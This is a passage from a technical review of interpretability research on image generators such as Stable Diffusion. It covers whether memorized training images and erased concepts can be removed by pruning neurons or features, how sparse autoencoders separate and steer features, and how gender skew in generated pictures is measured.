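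A later study, *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026), also located the copying in the early layers, using a different method. Lian, Cai and colleagues looked for the attention heads whose attention changes most when the model receives the caption instead of an empty prompt. Suppressing the caption's contribution in three such heads in each of the first four cross-attention layers lowered the similarity score for the 500 captions from 0.51 to 0.16. Doing the same in any later group of four layers left the score at 0.40 or more. This intervention was less targeted than switching off four neurons, and agreement with the caption fell from 0.30 to 0.26.

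### Triggering a copy and carrying it out

In their paper on NeMo, Hintersdorf and colleagues claim that value-layer neurons in the down-blocks trigger the copying and that other parts of the U-Net carry it out. On a poster about NeMo, they made the stronger claim that "all memorization is confined" to these neurons.

The evidence better fits the weaker claim, that the value neurons trigger copies of training images but don't store them. The neurons are too small to hold an image, so a later part of the model has to turn their signal into a particular face or podcast cover.

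Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for that part of the network but didn't find it. When they switched off a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers, the model either kept copying training images or produced ruined ones. They concluded that these neurons have no noticeable influence on memorization. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the convolutional layers store the pictures. If many neurons store a picture jointly, half of them may be enough to reproduce it, and a ruined image doesn't show what the network has stored.

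NeMo therefore shows that a verbatim copy depends on a few value neurons when the model receives the original caption, but not that those neurons store the image. Kowalczuk and colleagues later got the model to produce the same images with those neurons still switched off.

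## Whether switching off neurons removes what was stored

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour the idea that a small part of the model stores the training images it copies. Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that deleting the neurons they found would stop the copying "permanently", with no further training. Another group claimed that all memorized images depend on the same small set of weights.

### The case for a small shared store

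In *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace*, Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) studied the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used the same weight-times-activation score as ConceptPrune, a method from the same group. They drew ten sets of ten captions from Webster's 500. For each set, they selected the weights whose scores for those captions were in the top 1% and higher than their scores for an empty prompt.

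Each selection contained less than 1% of the weights, and the ten selections overlapped heavily. Chavhan and colleagues measured the overlap of two selections by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in at least one. Two random selections of 1% each would score about 0.005. The actual scores were far higher at every denoising step and were highest in the early down-blocks and the up-blocks.

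Chavhan and colleagues then set the selected weights to zero, producing ten pruned models, and tested each on the captions that had not been used to select its weights. All ten copied less than the intact model, and their FID on ordinary captions stayed close to the original. Given the same seed, the ten models also generated similar images. They concluded that memorization resides in a "potentially unique and compact subspace", meaning a small set of weights.

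The effect on new captions is better evidence for this than the overlap among the ten selections. Large weights tend to score highly whatever the caption, so many of them probably appear in all ten. Comparing the captions with an empty prompt also keeps weights that respond to any caption, memorized or not. A comparison with ordinary captions would have excluded those. The shared weights may therefore matter for memorized captions only because they help the generator follow text in general.

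Chavhan and colleagues also made the model memorize new images by fine-tuning it on a dataset in which 100 images appeared 50 times each. An established test for copying found eight true copies before pruning and none afterwards. This test, like all their others, prompted the model with captions from its training data.

### Reproducing the images after pruning

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested other inputs in a study that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. All five developers of NeMo worked on the study.

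The image generator in Stable Diffusion 1.4 accepts any 77 vectors of the right length, including vectors that no wording would produce. Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned the model and then, without changing its weights further, searched for text vectors other than the original caption's that would make it draw a memorized image. They counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten seeds gave an SSCD score above 0.7. The table shows the share of verbatim images that met this standard, out of 112 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 32 for version 2.0.

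| Model | Pruning | Original caption | Other text vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 0.98 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | weight pruning | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | none | 1.00 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | weight pruning | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Weight pruning, the method of Chavhan and colleagues, held up better than NeMo. A single step of the search brought back 73% of the images after NeMo, but only 2% after weight pruning. After weight pruning, 150 steps brought back 91%.

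Template copies returned less often. By Di and colleagues' measure of copied foregrounds, the search raised the rate from 0.00 to 0.35 after NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.24 after weight pruning. It also produced a matching foreground for 7% of images that the model had not memorized.

Pruning may still protect an online service that accepts only written prompts. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tried an existing method that searches for prompts instead of vectors, and it didn't recover any memorized images. But someone who has downloaded the weights can feed in any vector.

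### Could a search force out any image?

A search of this kind might succeed even if the model had stored nothing. The text vectors contain 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than enough to describe an image whose latent has only 16,384. Kowalczuk and colleagues confirmed this possibility by using 1,000 search steps to make the intact model reproduce each of 100 ordinary photographs it had not memorized.

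Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore limited the main test to 50 steps, where the search almost never reproduced a non-memorized image. They give the rate as 0.02 in their text and in an appendix, but as 0.00 in their main table. The rate rose to 0.08 at 100 steps and 0.25 at 150. Memorized images usually needed no more than ten steps, while the typical ordinary photograph needed about 500.

They also ran the search on pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated from ordinary captions. These took about 200 steps, even though the model could clearly draw them. The speed of the search therefore doesn't depend only on whether the model can draw a picture, and memorized images are unusually easy to reach.

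Limiting the size of the text vectors sharpened the contrast between memorized and non-memorized images. When Kowalczuk and colleagues kept the vectors smaller than any they had obtained from real text, the search still reproduced memorized images from the pruned models within 50 steps, but took 10,000 steps to reproduce non-memorized ones.

The difference between memorized and non-memorized images is one of degree, and Kowalczuk and colleagues chose the limit of 50 steps after seeing where the two separate. The search also adds some information, since 50 steps raised the average similarity for non-memorized images from 0.17 to 0.48. But the search almost always fails on non-memorized images, so what it adds can't explain a success rate of 0.99 on memorized ones. The pruned model must still contain most of what the search needs to reproduce them.

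### Three arguments against locality

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local. They base this on the text vectors that trigger a copy, the activity these vectors cause, and the weights that the pruning methods select for them. Much of the analysis uses 100 sets of text vectors, called triggers below, that all reproduce the same memorized image.

The searches for these triggers started from 100 random points. Every search succeeded, and each trigger stayed fairly close to its starting point. The triggers ended up even further apart than the starting points were. Starting from 100 unrelated captions gave much the same result. Text vectors therefore don't have to resemble the original caption to produce the image.

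This finding concerns the model's inputs and doesn't show where the weights store the image. Many different inputs could lead to a single place in the network. Two triggers can be far apart and still have the same effect on the relevant neurons, because each value neuron computes only one weighted sum of a text vector, and different vectors can give the same sum.

Kowalczuk and colleagues addressed part of this gap by comparing the activity that different triggers caused in the first denoising step, using the same starting noise. In the value layers, the activity from two triggers for the same image differed about as much as the activity from the captions of two different memorized images. In the feed-forward layers, it differed slightly less.

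However, this comparison gives every neuron equal weight, so it could easily miss a small group that behaves consistently. Suppose a layer has 400 neurons, and four have exactly the same activity under every trigger. If the other 396 vary as much as they do between unrelated captions, the average squared distance falls by only about 1%. NeMo typically selects a group this small for verbatim images, so the comparison needs to be able to detect one.

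In layers that work directly on the image, the captions of different memorized images did produce clearly more varied activity, and this effect was stronger in deeper layers. Kowalczuk and colleagues expected this because different captions lead to different pictures. It also fits with several triggers starting out differently and then converging on the same internal state.

The argument from weights rests on how much each pruning method's selections for two triggers overlap, where a score of 1 means identical selections. Weight pruning scored below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo scored above 0.8 in every layer except the first, where it scored about 0.6.

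NeMo's high scores mean little because Kowalczuk and colleagues counted two triggers as agreeing perfectly in a layer if a method selected no weights there for either one. NeMo selected none in the second, sixth and seventh layers. It found most of its neurons in the first layer, so its score of 0.6 there is the informative one, though even that could be too high if NeMo selected nothing in that layer for some triggers.

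An overlap of 0.6 is large. Two sets of four neurons score 0.6 if they share three, because three of the five neurons involved are in both. Two random sets of four from a layer with hundreds of neurons would usually share none. So the score alone doesn't show that the selections are inconsistent. The stronger evidence against local storage is that selections for the same image agreed about as well as selections for different images, which suggests that whatever these weights do isn't specific to one picture.

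Chavhan and colleagues had measured the same kind of overlap. They found that different captions led to similar selections of weights, and inferred a shared store. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that triggers for one image led to selections no more alike than those for different captions, and inferred that there was no local store. Both results would occur if the selected weights pass on text signals that many memorized captions use, and the pictures are encoded elsewhere.

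Kowalczuk and colleagues tested NeMo more directly by pruning repeatedly. They pruned the model, searched for new triggers, pruned the neurons that NeMo found for those, and continued for five rounds. In every round, the triggers found by a new search reproduced at least 99% of the images. After several rounds, NeMo sometimes found no neurons to prune for a trigger that still worked. The neurons it finds for one input are clearly not all the neurons that can start the copying.

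### Removing the images by changing more of the model

Pruning more weights did stop the search from succeeding. In the feed-forward layers, pruning the top 2% of weights instead of 1% lowered the success rate to 0.54, pruning 5% lowered it to 0.08, and pruning 10% lowered it to 0.01. But pruning 10% also made the pictures much worse, raising the FID on everyday captions from 14.4 to 37.3. Images for paraphrases of the memorized captions also matched their prompts less well. A model that has lost much of its ability to generate images will also copy less, so this result doesn't show whether the pruned weights contained the memorized images.

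Kowalczuk and colleagues then retrained all the model's weights. For each memorized image, they made a set of varied pictures with similar content, and trained the model to produce these from text vectors that had triggered a copy of the memorized image. They also mixed in ordinary captioned images to preserve the model's general ability.

After five passes through the memorized images, the search succeeded for 2% of them, and FID improved slightly, from 14.4 to 13.6. Training on the ordinary images alone left the success rate at 98%, so the varied images were essential. The same method lowered the success rate to 6% in Stable Diffusion 2.0. The procedure takes about two and a half hours for 112 images on one graphics processor.

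The retrained model's pictures scored lower than the intact model's on the preference metric PickScore, a drop that FID didn't show. A short round of further training on ordinary images closed most of the gap, and the memorization rate stayed low, at 0.03.

The figure of 2% also depends on the length of the search. When Kowalczuk and colleagues doubled the search to 100 steps and started from random vectors, they recovered 29% of the images from the retrained model. For comparison, 100 steps reproduced 8% of non-memorized images in the intact model, though that search started from the images' own captions. Many memorized images had evidently become harder to recover but were still easier to recover than non-memorized ones. Retraining with longer searches lowered the 29% to 5%.

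Retraining every weight would work whether the whole model or only a small part of it stored the images, because it changes every part. Its success is therefore weak support for spread-out memorization, although Kowalczuk and colleagues take it as support. They also tried LoRA, which takes less computation and makes a restricted kind of change to many layers, but it failed even after 50 passes. LoRA restricts the form of the changes more than their location, so its failure isn't strong evidence of spread-out storage either. Retraining one type of layer at a time would be more informative.

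### The route to an image and the place that stores it

The dispute becomes clearer if we separate the stored image from the routes to it. A route is the chain of activity that leads from a particular text input to the image. The statement that a memorized image "depends on" a few neurons could mean any of the following:

- The model needs the neurons to reach the image from its original caption.
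- The model needs the neurons to reach the image from any text input.
- The neurons store the image.

The NeMo study and its successor agree that the model usually needs these neurons to reach the image from its original caption.

The model can still draw a near-identical copy of the image with these neurons switched off (the 0.99 in the table), so not every route to the image needs them, and they are not the only place where the model stores it. They are also too small to hold much of a spare copy.

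Chavhan and colleagues used only ten captions to select which weights to prune, yet pruning them stops the copying for hundreds of other captions. Kowalczuk and colleagues repeated this with random sets of ten captions and found that the model could still reproduce only 1% of verbatim images from their captions. Pruning these weights also obstructed the search more than NeMo did. The weights seem to matter for many captions, but without them the model can still produce most of the images from other inputs.

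None of this shows where the model stores the images. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that their evidence refutes locality, but both pruning methods search only particular types of layer. They acknowledge that convolutional or self-attention layers might still show signs of local storage. If a small group of convolutional neurons stored an image and many text inputs could reach that group, pruning value neurons would fail in the way they observed.

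Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest an explanation that would reconcile the two studies. A memorized image may correspond to a distinctive internal state, and the text need not be exact as long as it pushes the model towards that state. Kim and No mention earlier work that similarly describes memorized images as sharp, isolated peaks in the model's learned distribution. A few value neurons could then be essential for producing the image from one caption, while other inputs could produce it without them.

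*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (November 2026) fits this explanation better than its title suggests. Lian and colleagues found that 61% of NeMo's neurons belong to the heads that their method selects. Their method selects three of the eight heads in each layer, so chance alone would give about 38%, and the two methods agree moderately. But they tested their method with the original captions, so their results concern the route from the caption. They suggest that the early layers act as "semantic routing bottlenecks", where the text first determines the subject and layout of the picture.

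Suppose that switching off 20 neurons makes a model paint the sign white when the prompt is "a white stop sign". The model may still store the link between stop signs and red, and other descriptions, such as "a white octagonal sign that says STOP", may trigger it without those neurons. A researcher should try such descriptions before concluding that the model has lost the link.

### What remains after concept erasure

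Developers also try to erase whole concepts from a model, as ConceptPrune does with Van Gogh's style. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied two such methods to memorized images. The original captions could still reproduce 11% of the images after one method and 29% after the other, but other text vectors could reproduce 98% and 97%.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* to find out whether erased concepts also survive. They combined six erasure methods with 13 concepts: four kinds of object, four artistic styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough cases in which the original model drew the concept and the edited one did not.

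They used sparse autoencoders to compare each edited model with the original and find learned features that responded less to the concept after the erasure. They then strengthened a few dozen of these features in the edited model and checked whether the concept returned in new scenes. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random features. They counted a concept as recovered if the share of images in which an automatic detector found it was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random features.

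By this standard, the concept returned in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28, but styles and copyrighted content returned in only 14 of 39. These totals are somewhat generous because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which layers to change and counted a concept as recovered if either one worked. Separately, the two ways succeeded in 22 and 37 combinations.

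The results also differ by which part of the model the erasure method changes. Five of the six methods change only the cross-attention layers, and concepts returned in 35 of their 54 combinations. The sixth, ESD-u, changes only other parts of the generator, and concepts returned in 5 of its 13 combinations. This would fit if editing cross-attention mostly stops the word "cat" from producing a cat but leaves the model able to draw one. But ESD-u is the only method here that leaves cross-attention unchanged, so something else about it could explain the difference.

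Further tests gave weaker results. For cats erased with a method called UCE, the main experiment had restored a cat in 76% of images. When Shi and colleagues fixed all the settings in advance and generated new images, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 for random features. Human raters gave more favourable results, recognising both a cat and the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for random features. A small test on FLUX.1 [schnell] covered one dog breed and one erasure method. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images, hardly more than the 8 of 48 for random features.

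Detectors can also mistake a fragment for the whole object. Some of the images that Shi and colleagues counted as successes contained cat fur but no cat. Failures are equally hard to interpret, because a different intervention might bring the concept back. Van Gogh's style, for example, rarely returned when they strengthened selected features, but it did when they added the whole average difference in activity between prompts with and without the style.

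The strengthened features also carry information from the original model into the edited one, and they can make a concept appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore leave open how much the edited models retain. But the added signal is the same at every position in the image and for every prompt, so it can't specify where a particular cat's ears and paws should go. When a complete cat appears in the right scene, the edited model has probably supplied much of that detail.

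## Separating neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off to correct a failure can have other effects too. To deal with this, researchers can work out everything a neuron contributes or replace neurons with learned features that each respond to one thing.

### What single neurons contribute in CLIP's image encoder

In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied neurons in the feed-forward layers of CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector. These neurons show how thoroughly one neuron can mix responses to unrelated things, but they play no part in turning a prompt into an image, because Stable Diffusion takes its guidance from CLIP's text encoder, a separate network.

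The image encoder cuts a picture into patches and gives each patch a vector. It also has one extra vector, the class token, which collects information about the whole picture. Each layer adds its output to these vectors, and after the last layer a matrix $P$ converts the class token into CLIP's vector for the image. A neuron can influence that vector in several ways:

- The direct effect is what the neuron itself adds to the class token, without passing through any later layer. In CLIP it is almost the same for every image, so it reveals little.
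- The indirect effect is the total change in CLIP's vector when a researcher replaces the neuron's activity with its average. It includes everything the later layers do differently as a result.
- The second-order effect is what reaches the class token through the later attention layers and then goes straight to the output.

For an image $I$, the second-order effect is

$$\phi(I) = \sum_{l,h,i} a_i(I)\,A_i^{l,h}(I)\;P\,W^{l,h}u$$

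- $a_i(I)$ is the neuron's activity at position $i$, and $u$ is the vector it adds there when active.
- $A_i^{l,h}(I)$ is the attention that head $h$ of a later layer $l$ pays to position $i$ when it updates the class token.
- $W^{l,h}$ is the matrix that this head applies to the content it passes on.

Only the neuron's activity and the attention depend on the image. They determine how strongly the neuron acts through each head, while the model's weights fix the direction in which each head moves CLIP's vector.

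To compare the measures, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all neurons in one layer with their averages, then had CLIP classify photographs. Accuracy was 52.3% with the indirect effects removed and 29.6% with only the second-order effects removed. Removing the second-order effects does more harm, even though it removes fewer paths, because later layers partly compensate when a neuron's activity changes, which hides some of the neuron's importance. Those layers cannot compensate when the second-order effects are subtracted from the output.

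Each neuron's second-order effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, so a test on randomly chosen images could make an important neuron look unimportant.

For those few images, the effect points roughly along a single direction $r$. CLIP places text and images in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe this direction in words:

$$r \approx \sum_j \gamma_j t_j$$

Here $t_j$ is CLIP's vector for a word or short description, and $\gamma_j$ is its weight. An algorithm chooses a few texts from a pool of about 30,000 so that the weighted sum of their vectors is close to $r$. For one neuron, the chosen words included "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car. The pictures on which such neurons have their largest effects include both ships and cars. These accidental pairings also predict some of CLIP's misclassifications.

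The top few words only partly describe a neuron, because it took 128 texts per neuron to bring CLIP's accuracy close to its original level.

Neurons in image generators can also respond to several things. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) used gradients to create images that strongly activate a single channel of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For channel 25, the result was a jumble of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur. Ordinary generated images of dogs, cats and bears also activated it. Switching off this channel to correct a failure with cats could easily affect images of the other animals.

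### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity with learned features instead of neurons. It processes each activity vector $x$ in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + c\big)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, $b$ and $c$ contain weights that the autoencoder learns.
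2. A sparsity rule makes most of the strengths zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds the activity from the remaining strengths, $\hat{x} = \sum_i z_i f_i + b$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.

*LangFIR* (2026), a study of language steering, describes three common sparsity rules. Top-K keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. An L1 penalty instead makes active features costly during training, through the second term of the loss:

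$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures the difference between the original activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalizes feature use. Top-K needs no such penalty because it limits the number of active features directly. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss over many activity vectors, while the image model stays unchanged. The transcoders used to trace features through FLUX.1 are similar, but they predict a layer's output from its input.

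A small invented example shows how this can separate two mixed neurons. Suppose a ship adds twice as much to neuron A as to neuron B, and a car does the opposite. The decoder has learned the directions (2, 1) for ships and (1, 2) for cars, and the encoder computes

$$z_{\mathrm{ship}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{2A - B}{3}\right), \qquad z_{\mathrm{car}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{2B - A}{3}\right)$$

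| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Ship feature | Car feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Ship and car | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons respond to both objects, but each feature responds to only one object. Suppose a researcher wants to remove the ship from the third picture. Switching off the ship feature subtracts 3 × (2, 1) and leaves (3, 6), the activity for a car alone. Switching off neuron A instead leaves (0, 9). This also reduces the ship feature to zero, but it doubles the car feature to 6, changing how the network represents the car.

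With two neurons and two features, only one description fits each picture. Real autoencoders have far more features than neurons. For example, the one that He and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion's text encoder describes vectors of 768 numbers with 3,072 features, with 32 active at a time. Many descriptions can fit equally well, and the sparsity rule favours the one that uses the fewest features. If our autoencoder also had a feature with direction (1, 1), it could describe the third picture as 9 units of this feature alone. It might well learn such a feature if ships and cars often appeared together. Those pictures would then have no separate ship feature to switch off.

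A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features either. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image generators. Some reconstructed the generators' activity accurately but left many of their features unused.

### Naming and steering a feature

Training gives each feature a number and a direction but no name, so researchers usually name it by looking at the images or prompts that activate it most. These examples can be ambiguous, because a feature that is active on speckled brown birds might represent the speckles, the colour or the birds.

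Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested how well such examples explain a feature, using features from networks that recognise images rather than generate them. They gave a language model examples for a feature and had it predict which of two new, similar images activated the feature more. In one test on bird photographs, it was right 66.3% of the time when given the images with the highest activity (chance is 50%). Adding images with low activity raised this to 73.0%, and also adding pictures that showed what changed when the feature became stronger or weaker raised it to 74.8%. On a broader collection of photographs, the pictures showing these changes lowered the score from 76.9% to 76.2%. They seem to help most when a feature's meaning depends on a fine visual distinction.

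To steer a feature, a researcher multiplies its strength by a factor $s$ and adds the resulting change to the original activity:

$$x' = x + (s - 1)\,z_i f_i$$

The formula adds only the change, so whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged. If the feature is inactive, $z_i$ is zero and multiplying it does nothing, so to insert something new the researcher has to add a chosen amount of $f_i$ directly.

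The same approach works on both the text encoder and the image generator. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) extracts features from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and changing them alters the vectors before they reach the image generator.

### Erasing a concept with one feature

He, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Neuron Works*, tried to stop Stable Diffusion 1.4 from generating nudity. They trained an autoencoder on activity from the ninth block of the text encoder, using 30,000 prompts. Their "neuron" is a feature the autoencoder learned, so changing it can alter all 768 coordinates of a text vector.

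To find the right feature, they had a language model write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a photo of a naked woman" and "a photo of a woman". They discarded every feature that was also active on the prompts without nudity and ranked the rest by

$$s_i = n_i\,\bar{z}_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of token positions at which feature $i$ is active and $\bar{z}_i$ is its average strength. A feature scores highly if it is active often and strongly. The top feature for nudity was number 2755.

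He and colleagues then changed the text vector $h$ of each prompt as follows:

$$h' = h - \lambda\,z_i^{c} f_i$$

The strength $z_i^{c}$ comes from a list of words for the concept, such as "naked" and "topless", not from the user's prompt. The method therefore pushes every prompt away from nudity by an amount that depends on $\lambda$, even if the feature was inactive. That could help with prompts that lead to nude images without mentioning nudity.

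Given prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, the original model generated pictures in which a detector found 646 exposed body parts. Changing one feature reduced the count to 25, and changing 20 reduced it to 17. The best of nine other methods reduced it to 34.

Images generated from everyday captions changed little. Their image-text agreement score fell from 31.34 to 30.97, and their FID relative to the original model's images was 15.85, compared with 16.64 to 23.45 for the competing methods with a reported FID. With 10 or 20 features, other content began to change noticeably once $\lambda$ exceeded 1.

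The method worked less well for violence. The share of images that a detector flagged fell from 40.1% to 17.7%, and two of the rival methods did better. For guns and knives, He and colleagues give only example images. Prompts designed to get around such protections still sometimes worked. One set produced nudity in 42.6% of attempts, down from 98.7%, and another in 6.3%, down from 83.1%.

These results show that changing the text vectors along a single direction can suppress most nudity, but they leave doubts about the feature itself. The autoencoder may describe the prompts in the main test unusually well, because its training data included prompts from the same collection. He and colleagues also compared their method with other erasure methods, but not with equally large changes along random features.

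### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

He and colleagues chose their feature because it was active on the right prompts, and then found that changing it had the desired effect. Research from 2026 on language models shows that changing a feature chosen this way doesn't always have the desired effect.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model with questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model often made up an answer, even though one autoencoder feature was active for 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones. If this feature controlled the model's caution, amplifying it should have made the model decline to answer more often, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined.

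Another behaviour could be detected and controlled with the same direction in the model's activity. The model normally put formatting marks around JSON, a type of structured data. This single direction distinguished answers with the marks from answers without them, and adding it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple example of how predicting an output can differ from affecting it. Two coordinates always have the same value, but only the second affects the output. The first then predicts the output perfectly, although changing it alone doesn't change the output.

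Guo and colleagues recommend choosing features by their estimated effect instead:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta \cdot \nabla F\big]$$

$\Delta$ is the planned change in activity, $\nabla F$ is the gradient of the output with respect to that activity, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts. They switched off single features in four language models and checked whether the output rose or fell as predicted. Gradient estimates for the individual prompts predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on how the feature and the output vary together.

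That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The weaker method looked only at the last token, so it often predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as wrong. Gradients also have limits, since most of the estimates were off by more than half when the researchers steered features at five times their highest normal activity.

Researchers have only partly tested whether features that detect a concept in image models can also control it. Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a feature in Stable Diffusion 1.5 that was active on human figures, and images optimized to excite it also showed human figures. But steering with it mostly produced uniform gray-blue pictures. They examined only a few features in detail and judged the pictures by eye. They also steered with 500 times the feature's highest normal activity, so the pictures may have failed because the change was too large.

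Features can also help shape a concept without being active on its words. Mazur and colleagues found such features in FLUX.1, and a search based on activity would miss them.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, ran a larger test with 20 kinds of object in SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The method ranks features by how much more active they are on one object than on the others, then selects the smallest set that lets a simple classifier detect the object almost as well as with all the features. Baker set the strength of the change using a second classifier on the same layer's activity. The goal was for it to recognise the object in no more than 5% of the patches where it had before.

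In the finished pictures, however, the object was still recognisable 32.4% of the time. Baker notes that later blocks and the text can restore an object after one block has lost it. The strength limit may also have been too low for some objects. When Baker chose the strength by checking generated test images, instead of relying on what a classifier could detect inside the model, the object was recognisable in 17.3% of pictures. SAeUron, an earlier method that also uses test images to choose the number of features, left the object in 6.3%.

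Baker also used the selected features to insert objects. When the strengths were chosen automatically, an image classifier's score for the inserted object changed about twice as much as its average score for the other objects. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because a score can change without the object appearing.

Xu and colleagues had more success with details such as colour and material. For a request such as "red dress", their method finds the feature whose most activating image patches best match the words, then adds that feature's direction in the area of the dress. They tested 1,000 cases. In the best setup, a single feature achieved 86% of the improvement from a direction computed using the desired image. They chose the best strength for each case afterwards, so the result looks better than it would in normal use. In one example, doubling the strength brought the object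 no closer to the request but nearly doubled the changes elsewhere in the picture.

### How suppressed behaviour can return

Even a feature that controls a behaviour may be only one of several ways to produce it. One reason is that later layers can compensate, as they do in CLIP's image encoder. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describe the same effect, called self-repair, in language models.

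Self-repair can happen without a backup component that activates only when another fails. Some late neurons in language models normally counteract an earlier component and become less active when it is switched off. Suppose the earlier component adds 10 to a word's score and a later one subtracts 4 in response. Switching off the earlier component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 6.

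Suppressing the right features may not remove the behaviour, either. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that language models could recover suppressed behaviour while the chosen features stayed suppressed.

Some of these worries also apply to image models. The results from CLIP's image encoder are direct evidence of self-repair, but the encoder is not a generator. Self-repair in a generator could explain why objects remained in Baker's experiment, but so could the continuing influence of the text or an incomplete change at the edited block.

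There is stronger evidence that suppressed content can return in image generators. Kowalczuk and colleagues found this for memorized images, and Shi and colleagues found it for many erased objects. Designed prompts still produced nudity for He and colleagues, so different wording can sometimes get around a change to one feature.

None of these image studies repeated the test by Cui and colleagues, who kept the chosen autoencoder features suppressed and searched for other activity that restored the behaviour. For the stop sign, that would mean holding a "red sign" feature at zero inside the generator and looking for a change elsewhere that turns the sign red again.

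## Gender and other choices the prompt leaves open

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, so a picture of a man doesn't contradict it the way a red sign contradicts "a white stop sign". A skewed default therefore shows up only in a count over many seeds. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) reports that women appeared in 5.55% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images for "A photo of a CEO" and in 97.22% of those for "A photo of a housekeeper".

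Finding the cause therefore means identifying both what in the model determines the gender of the person in each picture and what makes one gender far more common than the other. Different parts of the network may be responsible for the two.

### Measuring a skewed default

Suppose that 100 seeds for "a photo of a doctor" produce 85 men and 15 women. To say how skewed this is, a researcher needs a reference distribution, which gives the shares the model ought to produce. A common measure, the fairness discrepancy (FD), is the distance between the two:

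$$\mathrm{FD} = \sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - p_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of images showing group $i$, and $r_i$ is that group's share in the reference. The result depends heavily on the reference, as these invented figures show:

| Reference | Men | Women | FD of the 85:15 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | 0.495 |
| Doctors working in one country | 60% | 40% | 0.354 |
| Doctors in the training images | 80% | 20% | 0.071 |

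Choosing among these rows is a value judgement that no measurement can settle. Someone who thinks an image generator shouldn't suggest who can be a doctor would choose equal shares. The second row suits people who want the pictures to resemble the workforce, but they must then pick a country and a year. The third row tests only whether the model exaggerates its training data.

Most of the studies below use equal shares as the target. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) sort people into three age groups (under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over), so a perfect score would, oddly, require a third of the doctors to look younger than 20.

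The skew also has to be computed separately for each occupation. If a model draws 90% men for "doctor" and 90% women for "nurse", the pooled images are balanced. The sampler's settings should stay fixed too, since they might affect the proportions. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) investigates whether they do. The labels usually come from a classifier that sorts faces into two genders by appearance, and they can't be checked against the people's actual genders because the people don't exist.

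### DiffLens: features in the middle of the U-Net

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for learned features that control gender, age and race. Their method, DiffLens, reads activity in the bottleneck, the middle block of the U-Net. Earlier work had found that this activity represents the picture's content in an editable form.

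The tests covered two models, P2 and Stable Diffusion. P2 generates faces without a text prompt, so only the results from Stable Diffusion, which takes one, bear directly on prompts that leave something open.

DiffLens works in four steps:

1. A k-sparse autoencoder (one with the Top-K rule) rewrites the bottleneck's activity. It has 4,096 features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. In the main P2 tests, $k$ is 32.
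2. A simple classifier learns to predict a group, such as "male", from the bottleneck's activity. DiffLens then estimates how much each feature contributes to that prediction.
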